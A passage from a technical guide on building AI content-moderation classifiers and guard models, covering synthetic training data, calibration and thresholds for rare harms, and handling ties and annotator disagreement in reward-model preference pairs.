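The simplest way to generate synthetic examples is with a template, a fixed pattern with slots for details. When OpenAI had almost no examples of self-harm content, Markov and colleagues filled templates with random details and gave them to GPT-3 as prompts. They used the output to train both a first classifier and the annotators. For categories that stayed rare, they prompted the model with real examples and had people label the output.

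Another design starts from a written policy. Builders divide the policy into narrow subcategories and generate examples for each, so coverage depends on which harms the policy's writers thought of, rather than on what appeared in traffic.

Builders use matched pairs to stop a classifier from judging by topic. Each pair has a harmful and a safe example that share a subject and much of their vocabulary but differ in intent. For example, both might ask about the same scam, one from someone who wants to run it and the other from a bank training its staff. Suppose the word "malware" appears in 900 harmful examples and 100 safe ones. A classifier that relied only on that word should give a score of 0.90. If builders add 800 safe examples that contain the word, that score should fall to 0.50, and the classifier has to use the rest of the text.

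Pairing also balances the classes within each topic, which raises scores as any balancing does. If 2% of real prompts about malware are harmful, a malware prompt with no sign of intent would score 0.50 with pairing instead of 0.02.

### OpenAI's results on production traffic

Markov and colleagues used a contrastive template to correct an early classifier that had confidently labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. They wrote sentences that attached a negative description either to a group of people, for a hateful example, or to an object such as a black blanket, for a safe one. Neither the description nor the name of a group was then enough alone to predict the label.

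They measured the effect of 69,000 curated synthetic examples on production traffic, which few studies of synthetic data do. The first classifier in this table learned from about 90,000 public examples, the second also had the synthetic ones, and the third had a further 60,000 labelled production items. The figures are AUPRC, averaged over three training runs:

| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus production |
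|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Most graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Synthetic data improved seven of the eight categories, including four not shown here, but made the classifier much worse at ranking graphic violence. Adding real production data then improved every category in the table by more than the synthetic data had. The third classifier's training data still included the synthetic examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether they were still useful once the production data was added.

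As in the active-learning experiment, the individual figures may be imprecise, because the validation set probably contained only about nine hateful items, five about self-harm and 14 with graphic violence. Three training runs reduce the noise from training, but not from so few validation items.

A second version of the experiment suggests that differences in the type of text explain part of both the earlier gain on hateful content and the earlier loss on graphic violence. Markov and colleagues added 100,000 unlabelled production items and trained the classifier to represent them in much the same way as the labelled text. With this method, adding the synthetic examples raised AUPRC for graphic violence from 0.453 to 0.507 and lowered it for hateful content from 0.491 to 0.476.

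Adding a large amount of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse. OpenAI generated twice as many examples as it had labelled and assumed that each matched its prompt, so any text produced by a request for undesired content counted as undesired. Earlier studies had found that such data helped, but Markov and colleagues point out that many of those studies started with few labelled examples. OpenAI already had a large, carefully labelled dataset, and the wrongly labelled synthetic examples probably diluted it.

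### TWGuard's generated prompts

Chu and colleagues generated examples for TWGuard, their guard for Taiwan, for a different reason. Of their 669 real unsafe prompts, 621 came from an online forum and 48 from a chatbot, so a guard could have learned to treat the forum's style as a sign of harm.

One team took 882 safe chatbot prompts and had a language model write three unsafe variants of each. Annotators checked the results and kept 633, about a quarter of the 2,646 requested. Without that check, most of the new examples labeled unsafe would not have met the team's own definition of unsafe.

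To test the effect, the team compared the balanced guard from the previous section, which had the generated prompts, with another balanced guard trained without them:

| | Without generated prompts | With generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe training prompts | 535 | 1,168 |
| Safe training prompts | 543 | 1,168 |
| Recall | 0.977 | 0.962 |
| False-positive rate | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| AUPRC | 0.952 | 0.950 |

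On the test set of 665 prompts, false alarms fell from nine to five and missed unsafe prompts rose from three to five. The counts of unsafe prompts imply that all 633 generated ones went into training, so the test set contained only real prompts.

Chu and colleagues credit the generated prompts with helping the guard tell safe from unsafe content. But they also added 625 real safe prompts to keep the classes balanced, and these could explain the drop in false alarms equally well. The training data more than doubled, and the number of updates presumably did too. AUPRC barely changed, which suggests that the guard became slightly less likely to flag prompts in general and did not get better at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones. A fairer comparison would train both guards on the same 1,168 safe prompts and, for the guard without generated prompts, repeat real unsafe prompts in their place.

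The generated prompts may also have replaced one shortcut with another. About 93% of the unsafe chatbot-style prompts now came from a single generator, so the classifier could use that generator's style to predict the label.

### HaloGuard's boundary cases

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes a much larger attempt to build a guard from generated text. The developers wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and generated prompts for each. With translations into 46 languages and other variants, the collection has 1,259,451 records:

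| Kind of record | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless but close to a policy's boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless content | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The boundary records are meant to prevent false alarms on sensitive topics, and the ordinary ones on everyday requests. Many boundary records are the safe half of a matched pair. The generator usually imitates the length and tone of a real prompt, and both halves of a pair share that style. The developers also apply the same role-play framings and formatting to harmful and safe prompts, so that neither predicts the label. They keep each pair, with all its variants and translations, entirely in either the training data or the test data.

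The smaller of the two HaloGuard models averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open guards tested. The developers attribute this mainly to the boundary-focused data, but they don't report training a model without it. The newer base model, the quantity of data or the use of real prompts as style guides could also explain the lead. Some of these prompts came from the training portions of several of the benchmarks, which may have made the tests easier.

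The strongest evidence in the report comes from a mistake. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned that non-Latin script meant danger, and it was almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. They then translated the safe prompts too, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. These are the smaller model's false-positive rates by language group, with the make-up of each group's training data:

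| Language group | False-positive rate | Harmful share | Boundary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 45.4% | 46.7% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 26.7% | 44.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 28.7% | 55.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 30.1% | 49.0% |

The overall averages match a test on the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark. The benchmark includes only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai, so the two worst figures probably each come from a single language.

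The developers blame the high false-positive rates partly on a shortage of harmful examples in these languages. The table doesn't fit this explanation well, because the European and Semitic group has an even smaller share of harmful examples and the lowest false-positive rate. The Indic group also has the largest share of boundary records, so adding more boundary records may not help if the translations are poor or the base model performs worse in these languages.

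### Learning the generator's style

Generated data is riskiest when it supplies only one of the two classes, because a classifier can then predict the label from the generator's style. The same problem arises when harmful and safe examples come from different datasets. Classifiers can easily detect such differences. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of malicious-prompt classifiers, found that a simple model using a language model's internal features could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

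In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) replaced the real violating examples in four training sets with generated ones, kept the real compliant examples, and tested the resulting detectors on real data. The four sets covered toxicity, sycophancy and two kinds of false or unsupported answer. The researchers compared examples generated by ordinary prompting with examples generated by steering, which pushes a generator's internal activations towards a concept such as toxicity.

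Steering gave a better detector than prompting in only 29 of 112 runs, and in none of the runs on toxicity. Stronger steering produced text that showed the target behaviour more clearly, but it also made the texts more alike and changed their typical length. For sycophancy and for answers unsupported by their source, the more clearly the examples showed the behaviour, the worse the detector tended to be (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57, each over 28 runs). Keeping only the most blatant generated examples could therefore produce a worse classifier.

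Safe examples can also contain patterns typical of the model that generated them. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes response guards that learned to associate a model's usual refusal wording with safety, and finds this shortcut much weaker in guards trained on more varied safe responses.

Zhang and colleagues generated both classes, which should reduce the problem. They took four detectors that already had training on toxic or hateful text and trained them further on 67,452 generated texts, half of them hateful. Average F1 over four benchmarks rose for every detector, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. But one of those benchmarks consists of generated text. Separating it from the three human-written ones gives these changes in F1, in points:

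| Detector | Generated benchmark | Human-written benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | −0.8 |

Most of the improvement was on generated text. Style may not be the only reason, because the generated benchmark also covers the same 34 groups as the training data. The largest drop was in Cardiff-RoBERTa's F1 on a set of human-written tweets, from 90.8 to 84.6.

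The training data contained a clue of this kind, because the three commercial generators wrote hateful text far less often than the five open ones. If Zhang and colleagues sampled evenly from the texts with each label, the commercial models wrote about 5% of the hateful examples and 23% of the non-hateful ones. A detector could therefore gain a little accuracy by recognising the commercial models' style. Builders can remove this clue by using the same ratio of harmful to safe examples from each generator.

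Using several generators also helps. A detector trained on 10,000 texts about five groups had an average F1 of 72.4 when one generator produced the texts and 76.4 when all eight did. The gain held across five training runs and appeared on all three human-written benchmarks, so it wasn't limited to recognising machine-written text. The paper's prose gives slightly different figures, but they also show a gain.

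### SMOTE on text

SMOTE interpolates between numbers, so each text must first be converted to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Synthetic Feature Augmentation Improves Generalization Performance of Language Models* (2025) describes training directly on the interpolated embeddings. These embeddings have no corresponding text that a person could read to check that the synthetic example is harmful.

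*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) tests a variant of SMOTE that finds the real training text of the same class closest to the interpolated point and adds another copy of it. It compares this variant with six methods that generate text with a language model, on seven datasets of reviews, news, questions and emotions. None of the six did significantly better than the variant. The gap grew with class imbalance, reaching about 0.063 in macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) on a dataset with 28 emotions.

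This is better evidence for reusing real text than for SMOTE, because the variant never creates new examples. The comparison didn't include plain random oversampling, so the interpolation may contribute nothing. None of the datasets is about harm. By contrast, *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuned language models reached an F1 of 0.76 on imbalanced text, against 0.60 for SMOTE.

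### When generation is worth the risk

Synthetic examples seem most useful when there are almost no real ones. *Geometric Filtering* also cites evidence that their benefit shrinks once each class has more than 20 real examples. That threshold comes from general text classification and may be higher for a varied category of harm. In *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023), Hindi and Vietnamese classifiers trained on synthetic examples did about as well as those trained on the few real examples available, and sometimes better.

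Larger datasets can benefit too, though usually by less. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) started from hate-speech datasets with roughly 1,000 to 6,000 hateful examples each. Adding 10,000 generated examples suited to each dataset raised F1 by 1.1% to 8.1% in relative terms.

Synthetic examples are perhaps most useful for covering new kinds of harm. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled examples about six recent subjects of hate, including masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine. Training on these raised the F1 of two existing hate-speech detectors on a separate benchmark, one from 63.2 to 69.9 and the other from 61.1 to 72.7. On mask-related hate, the first detector improved from 57.1 to 70.2. Collecting enough real examples could have taken months.

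In OpenAI's case, synthetic data raised AUPRC for self-harm by only 0.023, and real production data then raised it by 0.535. Builders can use generated examples to train a first classifier that finds real cases, then replace the generated examples with real ones as annotators label them. They can only make that replacement if they record which examples are synthetic and which generator wrote each one.

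## Recalibrating scores and setting the threshold

After training a classifier, builders can change how they use its scores without changing the classifier. They can adjust the scores for any known change to the class ratio in the training data, fit a correction on labelled data that the classifier hasn't seen, and then choose a threshold.

### Correcting the probabilities

Builders who recorded what fraction of safe examples they kept can use the inverse formula to subtract a constant from every log-odds. To correct what remains, they label held-out items that have the same base rate as live traffic and fit one of these:

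| Method | New log-odds | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | log-odds + *b* | scores that are all too high or too low, as after undersampling |
| Temperature scaling | log-odds / *T* | scores that are too extreme (*T* above 1) or too cautious (*T* below 1) |
| Platt scaling | *a* × log-odds + *b* | both of these |
| Isotonic regression | any step function that never decreases | uneven errors, as after SMOTE |

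For the first three, builders usually choose the numbers that minimise log loss on the held-out items.

Temperature scaling can't undo a change in class ratio. It divides a score's log-odds by the temperature, and a score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so it stays at 0.5 at any temperature. But if the training data was balanced from a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.5 means a 1% chance of harm.

The order of the corrections can also matter. Suppose a message has a 10% chance of being harmful. Balanced training should give it log-odds of 2.4, but an overconfident network doubles this to 4.8. Dividing by a temperature of 2 and then subtracting 4.6 gives log-odds of −2.2, which is the correct 10%. Subtracting first gives log-odds of 0.1, or 52%. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) also calibrates at the original class ratio before correcting for the new one. Platt scaling avoids the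 problem because *b* can adjust for the difference, so it is safer for builders who have already subtracted the constant.

All these methods assume the held-out labels are correct. If those labels miss 40% of harmful items, as the training labels did in an earlier example, recalibration will reproduce the error.

Recalibration can't put items in a better order, because it can't raise a lower score above a higher one. If a filter removed all coded threats from training, the classifier may score them 0.01, the same as thousands of harmless messages. Recalibration can show that 0.5% of the messages with that score are harmful, but it can't identify which ones. Separating them requires new training data.

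### A threshold from the costs of errors

Suppose that a false alarm costs C_FP and a miss costs C_FN. Flagging an item with probability *p* of being harmful has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it.

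This threshold goes badly wrong on uncorrected scores from balanced training. Suppose that a million messages fall into four groups, with 10,000 harmful messages in total:

| True probability | Messages | Harmful | Score after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 600,000 | 60 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 340,000 | 340 | 0.09 |
| 4% | 40,000 | 1,600 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 0.99 |

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
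|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if the true probability is above 0.02 | 400 | 50,400 | 70,400 |
| Flag if the balanced score is above 0.02 | 60 | 390,060 | 393,060 |
| Flag if the balanced score is above 0.66 | 400 | 50,400 | 70,400 |

The second rule catches 340 more harmful messages but adds almost 340,000 false alarms. Balancing had already multiplied the weight of errors on harmful messages by 99, and the low threshold multiplies it by another 50, so under this rule a miss counts as 4,950 times as bad as a false alarm. Builders can correct the scores or raise the threshold to 0.66, which has the same effect here.

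Costs can also guide the choice of classifier. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared language models used as moderators by their expected cost per item:

cost = (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate + base rate × relative cost of a miss × miss rate

In Hu's comparison, OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items but flags only 10% of safe ones, had the lowest expected loss when at most 5% of content was harmful. But if 5% of content is harmful and both kinds of error count equally, it misclassifies 12% of items, whereas flagging nothing would misclassify only 5%. Hu compared the models' own verdicts, which in effect sets the threshold at 0.5. With calibrated scores and a suitable threshold, any of the models should do at least as well as flagging nothing.

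### How well guard models are calibrated

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open guard models on twelve benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. Even the best had an average expected calibration error of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. On prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

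Temperature scaling lowered the average error only from 21.1% to 20.5% for prompts and from 21.3% to 19.8% for responses when each guard's temperature was fitted on one benchmark and applied to all of them. Batch calibration treats a guard's average prediction over a batch as bias and removes it. On a set of harmful requests, this raised WildGuard's error from 6.3% to 30.6%, probably because the guard was right to give most of those requests high scores.

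Newer guards can have the same problem. Lek and colleagues measured an average error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.75% for their own LLaDA-Guard, a model that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text. On real chatbot prompts from the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest Qwen3Guard ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard (AUPRC of 0.90 against 0.85) but had a lower F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (0.69 against 0.78). A different threshold might have closed the F1 gap.

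LLaDA-Guard's probabilities need correcting too, because its formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If its comparison of the two labels were perfect and only 1% of texts were unsafe, a score of 0.5 would mean a 1% chance that a text is unsafe. Lek and colleagues point out that builders often don't know the real ratio of safe to unsafe texts.

Temperature scaling works much better when builders fit it on data similar to their test data. Hu pooled seven benchmarks, fitted a temperature on half the items and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures for six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

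About half of Hu's items are harmful, however, so these temperatures may not suit live traffic. Llama-3.1-8B catches 92% of the harmful items but also flags 85% of the safe ones. About 52% of its flags are correct on the benchmark, but only 1.1% would be correct if 1% of items were harmful. A temperature that calibrates the model's confidence in its flags on the benchmark would leave that confidence far too high in real use.

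ResponseGuard, a small guard for text and images, has the best result. A single temperature reduced its calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5% (Na, 2026, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*). Na cautions that benchmark results like these are better for comparing guards than for predicting performance in deployment.

### Scores that leave no room for a threshold

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Na tested one that gave 99.8% of items a score of zero or one. When Na allowed a false-positive rate of only 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

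Suppose that 30 of 1,000 safe items score exactly 1, the maximum, and the builders can accept only ten false alarms. Any threshold that flags one of these items flags all 30, so the builders must flag nothing. Recalibration would not separate these items, because it would move all 30 to the same new score.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested a fine-tuned safety classifier with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it lowered recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. It had a similar effect on a Llama model without fine-tuning. In one case, that model gave a safe input a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. Combining the scores from the two modes recovered much of the benefit of each.

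Asking a model to state its confidence as a number can also produce too few distinct scores. Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than the probability of the verdict word for all six general-purpose models. But when Chegini and colleagues used stated confidence with a false-positive limit of 1%, recall fell to zero on several datasets. Scores that are well calibrated on average may still not separate the few highest-scoring items.

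Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, studied coarse scores on phishing and spam emails. They set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate in two ways, by taking a quantile of validation scores and by using a conformal rule:

| Classifier | Distinct scores | False positives, validation | Recall, validation | False positives, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
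| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

For the two language models, temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave exactly the same decisions as the ordinary validation threshold.

The conformal rule compares each new item with *n* safe calibration items:

conformal *p*-value = (1 + number of safe calibration items that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

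The system flags an item if this value is at most 0.01. With 2,000 safe calibration items, that means it flags a new item if no more than 19 of them score as high or higher. This value is not the probability that the item is safe. The rule keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1% on average, as long as new safe items come from the same source as the calibration items.

The 4.0% for Claude may exaggerate the advantage of the conformal rule. If 4% of safe emails really score above the threshold, about 68 of the 1,705 safe validation emails should too, but a 1% limit allows only 17. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap if the splits are random. More likely, the validation threshold fell on a score shared by many emails, and the system flagged them all. In that case, moving the threshold up one step would have given the conformal result. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary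 threshold can match the conformal one if builders know where to put it.

More detailed scores helped more. Bista and colleagues averaged three varied GPT-4o runs, which raised the number of distinct scores to 105. The conformal rule then reached 73% recall with 0.5% false positives.

### Too few harmful examples

Builders can also set the threshold to limit the miss rate, which requires harmful calibration examples. Choosing the threshold that just meets the limit on those examples is unreliable. In a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016), thresholds chosen this way exceeded the error limit about half the time. The paper's alternative leaves a safety margin that depends on the number of examples.

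Calibration needs a minimum number of harmful examples. For a conformal rule that limits the miss rate to α on average, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, give a formula that requires 1/α − 1 examples, rounded up. To be 95% sure of staying within the limit, Tong and colleagues' method needs log(0.05)/log(1 − α), according to *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019). The last column gives the size of random sample that would contain enough harmful items for 95% assurance, on average, at a base rate of 0.03%:

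| Maximum miss rate | Harmful examples, average guarantee | Harmful examples, 95% assurance | Random items to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | about 97,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | about 197,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | about 997,000 |

If the threshold is set using only the minimum score among harmful examples, one example with an unusually low score can make the threshold so low that the classifier flags most traffic.

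Recalibration is also less reliable when there are few harmful examples. With ten, an intercept shift could easily put the odds off by a factor of almost two. Isotonic regression is riskier still, because it assigns a probability of zero to everything that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful example. No cost-based threshold would then flag those items, however serious a miss would be.

Builders can label fewer items by using weighted sampling like Pinterest's, which favours high-scoring items. If they take harmful examples only from high-scoring items, the limit on misses doesn't apply to harmful items with low scores.

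### Separate thresholds for rare categories

Li and colleagues show why an overall guarantee can fail to protect a rare class. They used records of 123 lung-cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years, and let a risk model clear low-risk patients without human review. With one threshold for both outcomes, the system's set of plausible outcomes included the true one for 91% of patients, close to the 90% target, but the system still cleared 39% of the patients who died.

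With a separate threshold for each outcome, the system cleared only 1.7% of those patients but sent almost 96% of all patients to review. The calibration sets contained about seven deaths on average, fewer than the nine the rule required. In moderation, where harmful items are usually much rarer than deaths were in this study, an overall guarantee could be even weaker.

The same problem arises between categories of harm, because overall recall barely falls when a classifier misses a whole rare category, such as hateful threats. Builders can give threats their own threshold if they have enough examples. Otherwise, they can use a cautious threshold from a broader category and send borderline items to human reviewers while they collect more examples.

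### When the base rate changes

Suppose that a coordinated campaign raises the base rate from 1% to 3%, but harmful and safe messages look much the same as before. The old scores are now too low, and the correction is:

new odds = old odds × (new base rate / (1 − new base rate)) / (old base rate / (1 − old base rate))

Here the odds roughly triple. A message that had a 1% probability of being harmful now has a 3% probability, so a cost-based threshold of 2% should flag it. If builders don't correct the scores, the classifier will let it through.

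A threshold that limits the miss rate or the false-positive rate doesn't need this update, because each rate depends on only one class. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* for cases where the class ratio changes but the content of each class does not. They tested such a threshold on posts about strikes from the Chinese platform Weibo, where censorship removes many reports of real strikes. Ordinary classifiers missed 67% to 100% of these reports, compared with 15% to 20% when the miss rate was limited to 20%. The proof doesn't cover filters that remove mainly unusual harmful examples, because these filters change the content of the harmful class.

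Builders can estimate a new base rate from unlabelled traffic. A method by Saerens and colleagues starts with the old base rate, adjusts every score, averages the adjusted scores to get a new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) found that this method competes well with newer ones if the scores are calibrated first.

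For very rare harms, such estimates are fragile. A simpler estimate uses the share of traffic that the classifier flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose 0.03% of items are harmful and the classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate rises to 1.05% without anyone noticing, the formula estimates a base rate of 0.086%, almost three times the true one. Regularly labelling a weighted sample, as Pinterest does, is more reliable.

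New labels can also show whether anything besides the base rate has changed. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains that AUROC stays the same when only the base rate changes. If AUROC changes by more than chance would explain, the content within at least one class has changed, and the formula above is not enough.

A threshold that worked well in testing can also miss its target when the content changes. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides confident cases itself and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. Its developers set the threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases, but on three new benchmarks, a version trained without a special calibration loss decided only 34% to 42%. Bista and colleagues found that BERT's false-positive rate rose to 2.1%, against a target of 1%, when safe emails came from a different source than the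 calibration emails. They recommend collecting new calibration data and resetting the threshold after every change to the model or its prompt.

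## Preparing preference pairs for a reward model

Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. They have to decide how to handle ties, split votes and labels that look wrong, and how many pairs should be about safety. These decisions change the gap between the model's scores for two responses, and therefore how strongly the reward model pushes a language model towards one of them.

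### From pairs to scores

Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

The gap between the rewards for responses A and B is the log-odds that an annotator prefers A. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the ideal gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

A language model trained on these rewards changes its behaviour according to the gap. In the ideal case:

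new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(gap / β)

The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. For example, a model might have only two possible responses, A and B, and start by giving each half the time. With β at 1, a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of A leads the model to give A 70% of the time. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the same gap multiplies the odds of A by about 4,800, so the model almost always gives A. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relation for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

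Every preference pair contains one preferred and one rejected response, so a reward model has no class ratio in the sense that a classifier does. Collecting more pairs about weapons doesn't shift all the rewards up or down. It also doesn't change the ideal gap between the rewards of the two responses in each pair, although choosing pairs according to which response won does.

Rewards for different prompts aren't comparable, because training only compares responses to the same prompt. A reward of 2 may mean a good response to one prompt and a poor response to another. Builders therefore can't turn an ordinary reward model into a safety classifier just by setting a threshold.

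Dangerous prompts can still be too rare for the model to learn from. Suppose that each of 100,000 pairs contains one response that complies with the request and one that refuses. In 99,000 pairs the request is harmless, and annotators prefer compliance 90% of the time. In the other 1,000 it is dangerous, and they prefer refusal 95% of the time. These are the shares of labels that two reward models would match:

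| Reward model | Harmless requests | Dangerous requests | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises danger | 90% | 95% | 90.05% |
| Always prefers compliance | 90% | 5% | 89.15% |

The second model would teach a language model to comply with dangerous requests, yet its overall accuracy is less than one percentage point lower.

Reward models seem to learn first the pattern that holds in most of their training pairs. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on votes for answers in online forums, where the longer answer tends to win. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The second figure then rose slowly as the models saw more data. Refusals are often shorter than answers that comply, so a model that learns to prefer longer answers could also learn to prefer compliance.

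If every dangerous prompt comes with two refusals, the reward model learns which refusals people prefer but gets no direct evidence that refusing is better than complying. Builders can check for this by counting how many dangerous prompts have one refusal and one compliant response.

### Ties

Suppose that 40% of annotators prefer A, 30% prefer B and 30% think the two are equally good. The reward gap depends on what builders do with the ties:

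| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | ln(40/30) | 0.29 |
| Count each as half a win for A and half for B | ln(55/45) | 0.20 |
| Fit the Rao-Kupper model | see below | 0.22 |
| Fit the Davidson model | see below | 0.29 |

Making annotators choose has the same effect as counting half-wins, provided that those who see no difference choose at random.

The last two rows use extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that give ties their own probability. Rao and Kupper assumed that people can't perceive a small difference in quality. In their model:

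probability that A wins = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + θ × e^(reward of B))

θ is at least 1, and a larger θ means more ties. A gap of 0.22 and a θ of 1.87 reproduce the 40%, 30% and 30% exactly. In Davidson's model, the ratio of wins for A to wins for B depends only on the rewards. That ratio is 4 to 3 here, so the gap is 0.29, the same as when builders drop the ties. The correct gap depends on why people declare ties, so neither 0.20 nor 0.29 is always correct.

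Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model always underestimates the size of the reward gap if the Rao-Kupper model is right and annotators pick at random when they see a tie but must choose. The error is small in the example, but if θ is 5, the ordinary model estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.58.

Many datasets have only one label per pair. Dropping ties from such a dataset also removes the evidence that the tied responses should get similar rewards. Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarization. For translation, they had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair.

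When the researchers added tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, performance fell. This supports the usual practice of discarding ties, which Chen and colleagues say Llama 3's developers follow. But with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model, adding ties did not lower performance, and the trained models stayed closer to the original model.

Training on ties also brought the rewards for tied translations closer together. On new tied pairs from the translation data, a model trained only on clear pairs had an average reward gap near zero but a standard deviation of 13.2. It gave one of two almost equally good translations a much higher reward, in no consistent direction. Adding ties to the training data and using the Rao-Kupper model reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. The share of tied pairs the model identified as ties rose from 33% to 72%, but the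 share of clear pairs it recognised fell from 87% to 75%.

None of this was safety data, and the nearest evidence comes from Liu, Ge and Zhu, who used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They corrected the gaps for the effect of forced choices and trained a small model with DPO. With θ = 5, the best value they tried, its accuracy on test pairs rose from 53% to 60%. Excluding ties, a larger model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 56% of comparisons according to one AI judge and 54% according to another.

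Forced choices on ties may not explain these gains. A θ of 5 implies that two equally good responses tie two-thirds of the time, and that ties are common even when one response is noticeably better. But when the researchers asked two language models which of the more than 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs were ties, one picked 847 and the other 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2%. The models may have been too strict, or the correction may help mainly because it makes training push the two responses further apart.

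Pairs with narrow margins can also be useful. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on forum pairs with different vote margins. A model trained on margins of one or two votes scored 79.9 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 85.2 for a model trained on margins of 11 or more. On RM-Bench, a test built from responses that differ only slightly, the model trained on narrow margins did better, scoring 75.2 against 71.1.

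In safety data, ties are most clearly worth recording when two refusals are equally acceptable. If annotators must pick one, the reward model may learn to prefer a particular refusal wording for no good reason.

### Disagreement between annotators

A tie means that people see little difference between two responses, but people can also see a large difference and disagree about which response is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, for which they obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five.

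One study counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses, unless every vote was a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better.

The researchers then read disputed pairs and noted the likely causes. One pair could have several, so the shares overlap:

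| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
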